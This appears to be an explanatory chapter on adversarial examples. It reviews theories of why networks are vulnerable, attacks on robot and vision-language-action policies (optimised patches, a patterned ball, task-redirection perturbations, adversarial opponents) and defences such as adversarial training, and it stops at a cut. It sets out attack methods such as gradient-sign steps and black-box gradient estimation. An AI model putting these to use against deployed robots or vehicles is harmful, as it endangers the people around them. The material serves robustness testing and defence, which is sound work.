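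A very simple classifier shows how small changes add up. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. Suppose the classifier multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and answers "plug aligned" if the total is above zero. An attacker can increase the total by raising every number that has a positive weight by 0.03 and lowering every other number by 0.03. Each change adds only 0.003 to the total, but together they add 3,072 × 0.003, or about 9.2.

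A change of 0.03 is just within the common budget of 8/255, so no single number changes visibly. Random changes of the same size would typically shift the score by only 0.17, because most of them cancel out. The chosen changes are therefore 55 times (the square root of 3,072) as effective. For a 224 by 224 image, which contains 150,528 numbers, they would be 388 times as effective.

### Near-linearity

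Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that this sum explains adversarial inputs in general. Neural networks are not linear, but they consist largely of nearly linear parts, so a small change in the image changes the score for a class almost proportionally. In place of the weights, the attacker needs only the *gradient*, which measures how much each number in the image affects the score.

If this explanation is right, one step along the gradient should be enough to fool a network, and it often is. In the best-known example, such a step makes a network label a photo of a panda as a gibbon. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that this change is too small to save in an ordinary image file, which rounds each colour to one of 256 values.

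But if networks were exactly linear, one step would also be the best possible attack. Salvatore and colleagues note that in practice, attacks work better when they take many small steps and recalculate the gradient each time, so the network's curvature must matter too. The sum also doesn't account for the usual size of the scores. A shift of 9 makes little difference if scores are usually around 50, so a full explanation has to cover why networks' scores are so small compared with the shifts an attacker can cause.

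### Networks that have learned nothing

For networks with random weights, there is a proof that scores are small enough. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* considers *convolutional* networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, before any training. The network gives one of two answers, depending on whether its score is positive or negative. For any given image, the proof establishes three facts that hold with high probability:

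1. The score is no further from zero than some constant a.
2. The gradient has a length of at least some constant C.
3. The gradient changes by at most C/3 anywhere within a distance of 2a/C from the image.

Together, these facts mean that an attacker who follows the gradient for a distance of 2a/C changes the score by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. This is more than a, so the answer flips. With a = C = 1, for example, the distance is 2, or about 0.036 per number when spread evenly over 3,072 numbers. The third fact is a precise form of near-linearity. With a further argument, one can show that a single step is enough at least 95% of the time.

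The result applies to networks with a fixed number of layers that do not get much wider from one layer to the next. It also excludes ReLU, a very common unit that replaces negative numbers with zero. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) covers ReLU networks of any width, but its proof does not give a way to find the change.

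The more serious limitation is that both proofs concern networks with random weights, while the networks people use are trained. Neither proof establishes whether training makes a network more or less vulnerable. The proofs do show that a network can be vulnerable without having learned anything from data.

### Changes that carry over to other networks

A change computed for one network often fools others. Elsayed and colleagues list earlier findings that such changes *transfer* between networks with different designs, between networks trained on different images, and even from a neural network to a decision tree, which works in a completely different way. A change that fools five networks at once is more likely to fool a sixth. In their own experiment, Elsayed and colleagues computed changes against ten networks. These changes fooled two other networks between 57% and 89% of the time. When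 they turned the changes upside down before adding them to the images, fewer than 1.5% of the answers changed.

Two networks with unrelated random weights would have unrelated gradients, so random weights cannot account for transfer. Trained networks must have something in common. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes transfer as evidence against the idea that each network has simply learned some quirks of its own, since different hastily written programs are unlikely to contain the same bug. (Knight and Leveson's students did make some of the same mistakes, but mainly where the problem itself was difficult.)

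Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks have useful information in common. Photographs may contain faint patterns that people ignore but that help predict the class, such as a fine texture that is more common in pictures of bicycles than of birds. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the answer. An attacker can then add the bicycle texture to a picture of a bird to push the network towards classifying it as a bicycle.

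*Ironing Out the Squiggles* uses birds and bicycles to illustrate a test in which researchers made tiny changes to pictures of birds until a network classified them as bicycles, and did the reverse with pictures of bicycles. They labelled every picture with the network's wrong answer, so all the labels looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on these pictures alone, and it did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. Only the tiny changes connected the pictures of birds with the label "bicycle", so the changes must have contained information about real bicycles.

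This is strong evidence that adversarial changes are not meaningless noise, but it doesn't explain why networks rely so heavily on faint patterns when the bicycle's shape is clearly visible. Salvatore and colleagues also object that networks trained to resist attacks differ from ordinary ones much more than ignoring certain patterns would explain.

### Many features in shared directions

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) looks for the cause in how networks store information. A network represents each feature of an image, such as an edge or a metallic surface, as a direction in a space with a limited number of dimensions. It can store more features than the space has dimensions if the directions overlap a little, which is called *superposition*. The overlap usually does no harm because few features are active at once, and the network learns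 to ignore weak signals.

Suppose a network has a feature for "socket on the left", and 50 other features overlap with it by 0.1. One fully active feature among the 50 adds a false signal of 0.1, which the network filters out. But an attacker who activates all 50 by 0.2 adds a false signal of 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, as strong as the signal from a real socket on the left. The attacker can repeat this at each layer. The resulting pattern would look like noise to a person, because the 50 features have nothing to do with sockets.

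Gorton and Lewis first tested this on very small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructed them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was active, since networks pack rarely active features more tightly. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped at one point, where the features formed opposite pairs. Conversely, training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition.

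Gorton and Lewis could test only one direction in ResNet18, a full-sized image classifier, because there is no known way to change superposition directly in a real network. They used *sparse autoencoders*, which try to reconstruct a network's internal activity from a small number of features. The reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, a many-step attack activated 2.8 times as many features as an ordinary image, but a one-step attack activated only 2% more.

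This evidence is indirect, and Gorton and Lewis accept that there may be other causes. Their robust small networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition. If the explanation is right, reducing superposition to protect a network also reduces the number of features it can represent.

### How much space each class takes up

Other researchers have looked for an explanation in the geometry of images. In a high-dimensional space, if a region fills less than half of the space, almost every point in the region can be very close to its edge. Several proofs use this property to show that adversarial inputs are unavoidable for any classifier, even a perfect one, assuming that the images of each class are spread smoothly through the space of all possible images.

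Real images do not fit that assumption. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank photographs to several sizes and found that, as resolution increased, each class was confined to an exponentially smaller share of the space. The proofs therefore don't show that attacks on real photographs are unavoidable, but attacks did get easier as resolution increased. Forcing a particular wrong answer took only slightly more change to the image than causing any wrong answer, and the difference narrowed at higher resolutions.

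Salvatore and colleagues focus on the network rather than the photographs. They consider the set of all images that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence, whether or not the images look like anything to a person. They argue that if this set extends in almost every direction, any picture will be close to it, and a tiny change will be enough to move the picture into it.

They measured the set for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 images in ten classes:

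1. Start with an image of pure noise, in which each of the 3,072 numbers is random.
2. Change it in small steps that raise the network's confidence in one class, such as "cat", keeping every number between 0 and 1.
3. Stop when the confidence passes 90%, and keep the image.
4. Repeat up to a million times, then measure how many directions the images vary in.

The last step used two measures. The *participation ratio* is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance of the images along one of 3,072 perpendicular directions. It is 3,072 if the images vary equally in all directions, and 10 if they vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others. The second measure compares each image's distances to its two nearest neighbours. These distances tend to be almost equal when there are many dimensions. This measure underestimates the number of dimensions when the true number is large.

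| Images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour measure |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Images that a standard network assigns to the class | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| The same for the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

The gap was even larger for a standard network trained on bigger photographs. There, the participation ratio was above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for the photographs themselves. The result was similar for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The set of images that CLIP matched strongly with a string of random letters had as many dimensions as the set it matched with "a photo of a bedroom".

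Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from zero to about 70%. The more robust networks had sets with fewer dimensions, and noise images had to change more to reach them. The images the researchers collected still looked like noise in almost every case, and the exceptions came from the most robust networks. In one of these, the sets for deer, dog and horse had participation ratios of only 80 to 140, and some of the images were recognisable as those animals.

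### What the correlation cannot show

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks cannot become fully robust until these sets have about as few dimensions as the photographs do. The comparison of 18 networks does not establish this, because none had been trained specifically to reduce the number of dimensions. Adversarial training may have made the networks robust in some other way and reduced the dimensions as a side effect.

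The method of measurement also links the two quantities. If a network is very easy to fool, a tiny change to a noise image is enough to make the network confidently classify it as a cat, so the collected images are still almost pure noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, nearly the same as the standard network's 3,060. The high figure is real, since the network does classify those images as cats, but it may be another way of describing the vulnerability rather than a separate cause of it.

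The relationship is also loose. One network had 43% robust accuracy even though its sets had participation ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000. The supporting theory, which treats each set as a simple ellipsoid, also has a gap. It predicts that a random image is about 22 units from a set with few dimensions and about 7 units from one that extends in every direction. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 per pixel can move an image at most 1.7 units, so under this theory most images would still be out of reach. The distances measured from real networks were often much shorter than predicted.

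A direct test would train a network to shrink these sets without showing it any adversarial images. If its robust accuracy rose, the number of dimensions would look much more like a cause.

### Whether people are fooled too

If people were immune to these changes, the human brain would prove that a visual system can avoid the problem. Elsayed and colleagues tested 38 people. They showed each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed it with flickering noise, and asked people to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The changes were large, shifting pixel values by up to 32 steps out of 255. For comparison, people also saw images to which the same change had been added upside down, so that it was just as strong but no longer lined up with the picture.

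People made more mistakes with the adversarial changes than with the upside-down ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference with a 95% interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for an experiment with the same numbers of participants, so this is probably the same data. The average difference was about two thirds of a standard deviation. In another condition, both answers were wrong. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the attacker's class more often than chance.

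Changes this large may hide important parts of a picture, so Veerabadran and colleagues also used much smaller ones, between 2 and 16 steps, and let people look for as long as they liked. In one experiment, people saw two versions of the same photograph, each altered towards a different class. For example, they might be asked which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. With changes of 2 steps, people chose the version altered towards the class named in the question 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that wasn't used to create the changes chose that version 85.3% of the time. Across all sizes of change and three such experiments with almost 400 people each, the average effect was between about 3 and 7 percentage points.

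The effect on people is therefore real but very small. People's answers about the same pair of pictures depended on the class in the question, so they were not just choosing the clearer picture. They rarely misnamed the object in a single altered picture, even at 16 steps.

Researchers disagree about whether people can anticipate a network's label for stranger images, such as patterns like television static that the network labels as an object. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can do so reliably. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* finds that agreement between people and networks fell almost to chance after controlling for the choice of images and answers, and attributes much of the remaining agreement to educated guesses from features such as colour.

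Altered images influence people much more when the changes come from a network made robust by adversarial training than from a standard one. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people altered pictures for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. The changes had a total distance of up to 30, which would be about 20 steps out of 255 in each pixel value if spread evenly over the image. When the changes came from the robust network, about 90% of people's answers did not match the original animal. When those changes were designed to make people see a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size from a standard network had hardly any effect.

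These people may not have been fooled. If a small change makes a picture of a dog look like a bird to most people, "bird" may now be the right answer. The usual definition of an attack assumes that no change within the allowed limit can do this. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that attacks on one robust system sometimes do, even at 8/255 per pixel.

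Robust networks still don't classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) created 1,008 images, each designed to make two of four robust classifiers confidently disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time on the images designed around it. The average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers could match each choice. But if one of the four had classified the images as people do, it would have scored about 86%. Another 17 robust classifiers, not used to create the images, agreed with individual people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The more robust of the 17 agreed with people no more often than the less robust ones.

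### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and none is complete. Random networks are vulnerable before they have learned any patterns, so predictive patterns cannot be the only cause. Near-linearity explains how thousands of small changes add up, but not why the same changes work on different networks. Predictive patterns explain that well, since networks trained on similar photographs learn similar patterns. They might also explain why the changes slightly shift people's responses in the same direction.

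The superposition and predictive-pattern explanations differ on what an adversarial change should contain. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a change towards "bicycle" should consist mostly of patterns that are common in real photographs of bicycles. If superposition is the main cause, the change should consist mostly of features that have little to do with bicycles but overlap with the bicycle feature inside the network. Researchers could test this by using sparse autoencoders to list the features that a change activates, then counting how often each appears in real photographs of bicycles.

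Other experiments would change one suspected cause and leave the rest alone:

| Suspected cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Near-linearity | Make a network's score curve more sharply around each image | Small changes do less damage, even in many-step attacks |
| Predictive patterns | Remove faint predictive patterns from the training photographs | Ordinary training produces a more robust network |
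| Superposition | Reduce the overlap between features without adversarial training | Robust accuracy rises |
| Sets with too many dimensions | Shrink the sets without adversarial training | Robust accuracy rises |

The effects tested in the last two experiments could be hard to separate in practice, since a method that reduces overlap might also shrink the sets. Researchers would need to measure overlap and set size in the same networks and find cases where only one changed.

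## Testing a robot with adversarial inputs

A builder can measure how much harm adversarial inputs do to a particular robot without knowing why they work. Ordinary trials sample the conditions the robot is likely to meet, whereas an adversarial test searches for the worst conditions within a stated limit. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pushed a simulated walking robot in four standard ways, with forces of up to 100 newtons in each direction, and it never fell in 1,000 trials. They then trained a program to choose pushes within the same limit, and the robot fell every time.

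### Stating the threat

The result of such a test means little without a *threat model*, which specifies what the attacker can change, what they know and what counts as harm. The table lists some possible changes for the arm with the plug.

| What the attacker changes | Example | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel | Malicious software alters each camera image | 8/255 per colour value |
| An object in the scene | A sticker or a patterned ball on the table | Its size |
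| A sensor signal | A false reading of the arm's joint angles | A few degrees |
| Another agent's behaviour | A second robot moves oddly nearby | Movements that are physically possible |

Harmful verbal instructions are a further risk, and a complete security test should cover them too.

An attacker with *white-box* access knows the policy's weights, while one with *black-box* access can only run the policy and observe what it does. Many attackers would be somewhere in between, and might know, for example, the public vision model that a company built its policy on, but not the finished policy. Builders have their own policy's weights, so they can run the white-box test, which is the most severe.

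The definition of harm determines what the search will find. When Shi and colleagues had their program minimise the walking robot's ordinary training reward, the robot walked badly but did not fall, because walking badly lowered the reward more than falling did. They made it fall by penalising the program for every moment the robot stayed up. For the plug task, harm could mean a missed insertion, a plug in the wrong socket or a dangerously hard push, and each may have a different worst-case sticker.

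### Searching for the worst change

The search needs a number that measures damage, such as the distance between the policy's action and the correct one. The gradient of this number indicates whether raising or lowering each pixel would do more damage. The one-step form of the attack changes every pixel by the whole budget ε in the more damaging direction:

δ = ε · sign(gradient)

The repeated form takes many small steps. It recalculates the gradient after each one and trims any change that exceeds the budget.

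Suppose the damage is 2u + v − uv/4, where u and v are the changes to two pixels and each must stay between −8 and 8. At the start, raising either pixel increases the damage, so the one-step attack raises both by 8, for a damage of 8. The repeated attack moves one unit at a time. Once u is above 4, raising v reduces the damage, so the attack lowers v instead. After 17 steps it reaches u = 8 and v = −8, where the damage is 24.

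A tester without access to the model's weights can estimate the gradient from pairs of trial runs. The tester shifts every pixel of a pattern slightly up or down at random, runs the robot, then runs it again with every shift reversed. The tester then changes the pattern a little in the direction of whichever shifts made the robot do worse. A pattern for a real object also has to work from different angles and in different light, so the tester varies these during the search.

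### Why a robot differs from a single image

An attack on a classifier has to work on only one image, but a robot's rollout has many steps, so the damage can accumulate or the robot can correct it.

In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated arms do a different task from the one in the instruction, such as turning on a stove instead of moving an object. They could change each pixel by up to 8/255. Changes computed from recorded images succeeded in 46.9% of rollouts, averaged over five VLAs, and changes repeatedly adjusted using live rollouts succeeded in 85.2%. Random noise almost never succeeded. In new layouts of the same scenes, the two methods succeeded in 43.2% and 75.9% of rollouts, respectively.

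The attack based on recordings, like a cloned policy, has no data for positions off the recorded path. In one scene, three patterns made from recordings produced actions closer to the attacker's intended ones on recorded images than the live-adjusted pattern did, but all three failed when the arm moved.

Live adjustment had a smaller advantage for patches, which succeeded in 53.5% of rollouts with live adjustment and 46.6% with recordings. On a real arm, a printed patch succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts with live adjustment and 4 of 15 with recordings, a difference that could be due to chance.

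Robots can also recover from an attack. Wang and colleagues studied attackers who see only the start of a rollout, computing patches from the first 30 images and applying them to the rest. OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, then failed in 81% of simulated rollouts on average, including those that would have failed anyway. When the patches were computed from only the first 10 images, it failed in 59%. The attack was weakest on tasks with short, tightly constrained movements, where the arm could correct small deviations before the end. On a real arm, a printed patch 18 cm square reduced success from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition.

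### Fooling the detector but not the car

The clearest evidence that fooling one component may not matter comes from driving. For *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed stop signs with patterns designed to hide them from object detectors, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and used the detection rates in a driving simulator. The strongest pattern made a detector miss the sign in 71% of frames, averaged over distance. But the simulated car stopped in time in every run at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, whichever pattern was on the sign.

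The 71% also overstates the patterns' effect. The same average for an ordinary sign is 66%, because that detector could not detect signs more than 20 metres away. The patterns often failed close to the sign, where the car had to brake. When the researchers redesigned the attacks to account for braking distance and the sign's apparent size, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points.

Commercial cars were even harder to fool. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four car models without access to their software. Across 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, the attack had no effect in 28 and worked reliably in two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

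One likely reason is that many of these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, so an attack must hide the sign every time the car could detect it. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each of 20 independent opportunities, it has only a 12% chance of hiding it at all of them. The same memory makes it easier to fake a sign, since a fake with only a 10% chance of fooling the car at each of those 20 opportunities has an 88% chance of fooling it at least once.

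### Patches and a patterned ball

In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Xu, Koh and colleagues tested three VLAs on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of ten manipulation tasks. They ran each task 50 times and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. The adversarial patches covered about 5% of the image, and computing them required only the weights of the image and text encoders. The table shows average failure rates.

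| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25% | 47% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3% | 14% | 65% |
| π0 | 15% | 19% | 46% |

OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a camera on the robot's wrist. The researchers pasted a separate patch into each camera's image, an attack that a single printed sticker could not reproduce.

One defence is to retrain OpenVLA's image encoder to produce nearly the same output with and without a patch. This reduced the failure rate from 100% to 66% with the optimised patch, and from 47% to 27% with a random patch, which is about the same as with no patch. The defence therefore removed most of the harm from random patches but only part of the harm from optimised ones. It worked less well against one older kind of patch, which still caused 78% of rollouts to fail.

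Patterns can also work on solid objects. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a patterned ball with a 3 cm radius in the robot's workspace. They searched for the pattern using paired trial runs, which took about a week on one graphics processor. They reported that, in simulation, the ball reduced average success by 31.2 to 39.9 percentage points for two VLAs, RDT and π0. The table gives averages over the 13 tasks. The hard version of each task adds clutter and varied lighting.

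| Policy and version | Success without ball | Success with ball | Drop in points | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT, easy | 60% | 27% | 32 | 54% |
| RDT, hard | 33% | 2% | 31 | 94% |
| π0, easy | 77% | 37% | 40 | 52% |
| π0, hard | 36% | 2% | 34 | 95% |

In tests of five of the tasks on a real two-armed robot, average success fell from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT and from 60.2% to 28.4% for π0. These drops of 25.6 and 31.8 points are about four fifths of the drops in the easy simulated versions of the same tasks. In simulation, the ball still reduced success by 14 to 19 points when it was visible to only one of the three cameras. Yang and colleagues compared the patterned ball with no ball, so a plain ball might also have caused some failures, as random patches did for OpenVLA.

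### A walking robot on flat ground

Shi and colleagues mainly attacked a four-legged robot running a policy that had helped a team win a contest in real underground environments. The policy rarely failed in ordinary use. The attacking program added errors of up to 3 degrees to the robot's estimate of its own orientation and chose the robot's speed commands, up to half a metre per second in each direction. The program could change both only gradually, because real sensor errors do not jump back and forth between extremes.

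The real robot lost its balance on flat ground, as the simulated one had, but it stayed up when the orientation errors were at most 2 degrees. In simulation, false orientation readings, the speed commands, and small forces on the feet could not make the robot fall on their own, but any two of them together could.

The researchers also asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to use joysticks to knock over a simpler simulated robot. Only three succeeded within five minutes. The program needed 1.4 seconds on average, even when it had limited information and could change its pushes only five times a second. A similar program also brought down a model predictive controller in simulation, so conventional controllers have such weaknesses too.

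Retraining the four-legged robot's policy in simulation, with the attacking program active 5% of the time, helped considerably. New attacking programs then failed to make the robot fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and it followed speed commands about as accurately as before. But retraining may protect a robot only against the kinds of attack used in it. In another experiment, the first attacking program could push the simpler robot only towards one side. After retraining, a new program made that robot fall by pushing it towards the other side.

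### Opponents that win by behaving oddly

An attacker without access to a robot's images or sensors may still be able to move around in front of it. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested this in games between two simulated humanoids. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner's policy had learned by playing against earlier versions of its opponent, which should have made it robust to a range of tactics.

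The researchers trained a new blocker against this runner for less than 3% as many steps as the runner had trained. The blocker never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary one. Blockers that went limp or moved at random won less than 1%, so unfamiliar behavior alone was not enough to make the runner fail.

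The runner's input included the positions of its opponent's joints, so the blocker's posture had the same role as a sticker. When the researchers replaced this information with a fixed value, the runner won 99% of games against the contorted blocker. But it did worse against an ordinary blocker, which then won 78% of games.

Retraining the runner reduced the contorted blocker's wins from 87% to about 10%. But a new blocker trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first one had. It used an ordinary physical tactic, lying down and tripping the runner.

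Later work has extended both the attack and the defence. Researchers found similar opponents for a Go program that plays better than any human. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) explored training against a varied population of opponents, a defence that Gleave and colleagues had suggested. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes simulated traffic that learns to cause failures in the cars around it.

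Defence may be harder when there are more than two parties. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), retraining against three adversarial agents did not converge on a good policy and harmed performance in normal play. An existing defence worked against a single adversary, but only if the defender already knew about the attack.

### Easier ways to attack a robot

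Someone who can put a patterned ball beside a robot could also cover its camera, move the socket or unplug the power. In MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack*, Gleave similarly said that attacking a system by adding a little noise to its images "doesn't seem realistic". Most of the published attacks had no effect on commercial cars, which supports the objection that such attacks are unrealistic. The objection is weaker if one pattern works on many robots, or if the attacker wants the failure to look like an accident.

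Adversarial tests can also expose failures that could arise by chance. Xu and colleagues noticed that their optimised patches resembled robot arms, and suspected that the policies relied too heavily on the appearance of arms, which are in every training image. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Li and Xu (2026) then added an ordinary-looking second arm to the simulated scene. OpenVLA's average success fell from 68% to 4%, and π0's fell from 92% to 45%. A factory that puts two robots side by side could create the same situation.

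Knowing the cause also suggested a defence. Software can use the joint sensors to work out where the arm should appear in the image, compare this with where the policy's visual features place it, and hide suspicious parts of the image if the two disagree. On a real arm, a printed patch reduced successes from 19 of 20 attempts to 5, and the defence raised them to 16. The defence would not detect a patch that changes only how the policy perceives the object to be picked up.

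The walking robot is a less clear case. Its natural orientation errors reached almost 3 degrees on flat indoor ground, close to the attack's limit. But to cause a fall, chance errors would also have to occur in a damaging order and coincide with the wrong commands, so accidental falls should be far rarer than falls under attack. An adversarial test can show that a failure is possible and how large a disturbance it takes, but estimating how often it will happen requires ordinary trials.

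After a successful attack, a builder can test whether the robot also fails in ordinary conditions by repeating the test with increasingly ordinary objects. If a patterned ball stops the arm, the next tests could use a plain ball of the same size, then the tools and cables that normally lie on the bench. A failure that persists through these changes needs fixing whether or not anyone would attack the robot.

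### Signs that a test was too weak

A robot may pass an adversarial test because it is robust or because the search was poor. Several results suggest a poor search:

- Many small steps do less damage than one large step. The repeated attack should normally find something at least as harmful.
- A larger budget does not increase the damage. Every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, so the worst case cannot improve.
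- The attack fails even without a limit. An attacker who can change the whole image could simply black it out, so the test software probably contains a mistake.
- The optimised pattern does no more harm than a random one of the same size.

The design of the test can also hide a weakness. A robot that withstands an attack computed only from recorded images or against a different model may still be vulnerable to one adjusted on its own live rollouts. Testing one disturbance at a time can miss dangerous combinations, as it would have for Shi and colleagues' robot. Each of their searches also tended to settle on one strategy, and they had to change the program's goal to find other failures, such as the robot's body hitting its own leg or a knee motor exceeding its limit. A tester should therefore run several searches with different goals and starting points. If the builder retrains the policy,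 the tester needs to search again, because the old attack may fail while a new one succeeds.

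## Training and other defences against adversarial inputs

Once a search has found a pattern that misleads a policy, the builder can add the pattern to the training data with the correct answer. *Adversarial training* makes this search part of every training step, so that the search always targets the network's current weaknesses. This method has the best test results of any defence so far.

### A minimum over a maximum

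Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average loss small after an attacker has done their worst to each image:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, f the network with weights θ, and δ a change within the budget ε. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers as follows:

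1. Take a batch of images and make a small random change to each.
2. Run the repeated gradient attack on each image for ten steps, moving each pixel value by 2/255 at a time and by no more than 8/255 in total.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, while also counting the loss on the originals.

The search makes each round of training about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one.

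Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Suppose a classifier can judge whether a plug is aligned either from one clear edge, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, or from 1,000 pixels. Each pixel is on average 0.02 brighter when the plug is aligned and 0.02 darker when it is not, with random variation of about 0.2. Adding up the pixels gives the right answer 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.03 can reverse these average differences and reduce accuracy to 6%. The same attacker can't hide the edge. Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that relies on the pixels, while adversarial training produces one that relies on the edge and is 90% accurate with or without an attack.

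### The record on CIFAR-10

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests published defences with the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack. In April 2026, its best network for CIFAR-10 had 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. Bartoldson and colleagues had published it in 2024, after training it on hundreds of millions of artificial images. An adversarially trained network from 2018 had 44.04% robust accuracy.

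To estimate what further scaling could achieve, they trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million images and fitted a formula:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E remains. B and E depend on the quality of the artificial images. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect images. Reaching human performance would take about 10^30 calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 chips.

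Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had mislabelled. The people's average accuracy was 90.46%, assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly. The researchers classed 727 of the images as invalid because the original object was no longer recognisable. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong label. Excluding the invalid images, accuracy was 79.49% for the network and 96.46% for people.

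Both estimates are 90%, which suggests that the benchmark has a ceiling. But the human estimate is based on only three people, and the formula extrapolates far beyond the networks it was fitted to. Invalid images also explain only 28% of the network's errors, so most of its errors are real failures.

### Adding noise and smoothing the image

A defence that requires less computation alters each image before the network receives it. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) added random noise to every pixel and then repeatedly applied a filter that smooths an image but preserves its edges. In their theory, the filter pushes an adversarial image back towards ordinary images, while the noise moves it away from the exact pixel values the attacker chose.

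Combined with adversarial training, this preprocessing achieved 74.32% robust accuracy under standard AutoAttack, slightly above the record. A network of the same size without the preprocessing achieved 71.41%. However, the noise changes the gradient each time an attacker calculates it, and when the attack averaged over many random draws, robust accuracy fell to 73.00%, just below the record. Accuracy on unaltered images was 90.12%, more than three points below the record holder's. The main advantage is that training took only about 35% as much computing.

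### Three kinds of error in robots

A robot may lose more from reduced ordinary accuracy than it gains in protection. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, tested this on a wheeled robot that follows a person. One network recognised the gestures that switched following on and off, and another steered using a laser scanner. They distinguish three kinds of error, illustrated here with the plug:

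- A *transient* error occurs at a single input, although the network is right about all the inputs close to it. The arm misreads one image and jerks.
- A *systematic* error affects every input. The arm always aims 1 mm too far left.
- A *conditional* error affects one set of situations and not the rest. The arm moves well in free space but goes wrong near the socket.

Over seven test scenarios, the gesture network misclassified 2 gestures when its adversarial training used a budget of either 0 or 1 steps out of 255, and 18 when the budget was 2 steps. The errors were spread across the scenarios, which fits the description of them as transient.

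For the steering network, they used a related method that proves the network will obey a safety rule on specified inputs. The rule was never to drive forward when the scanner detected something within 20 cm. The ordinary network completed all seven scenarios, while networks trained to three increasingly strict versions of the rule completed five, four and none. With the two less strict versions, the network failed only while driving forward, in scenarios such as a narrow hallway. These conditional errors probably occurred because a network trained to stop for near objects also becomes less likely to drive past slightly more distant ones.

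The ordinary network was also unsafe, because a chosen pattern of laser readings could make it drive forward with a large object 10 cm away. For a rule this simple, a builder could leave the network unchanged and add a few lines of conventional code to block forward commands whenever a reading is below 20 cm.

### Whether the cost has fallen

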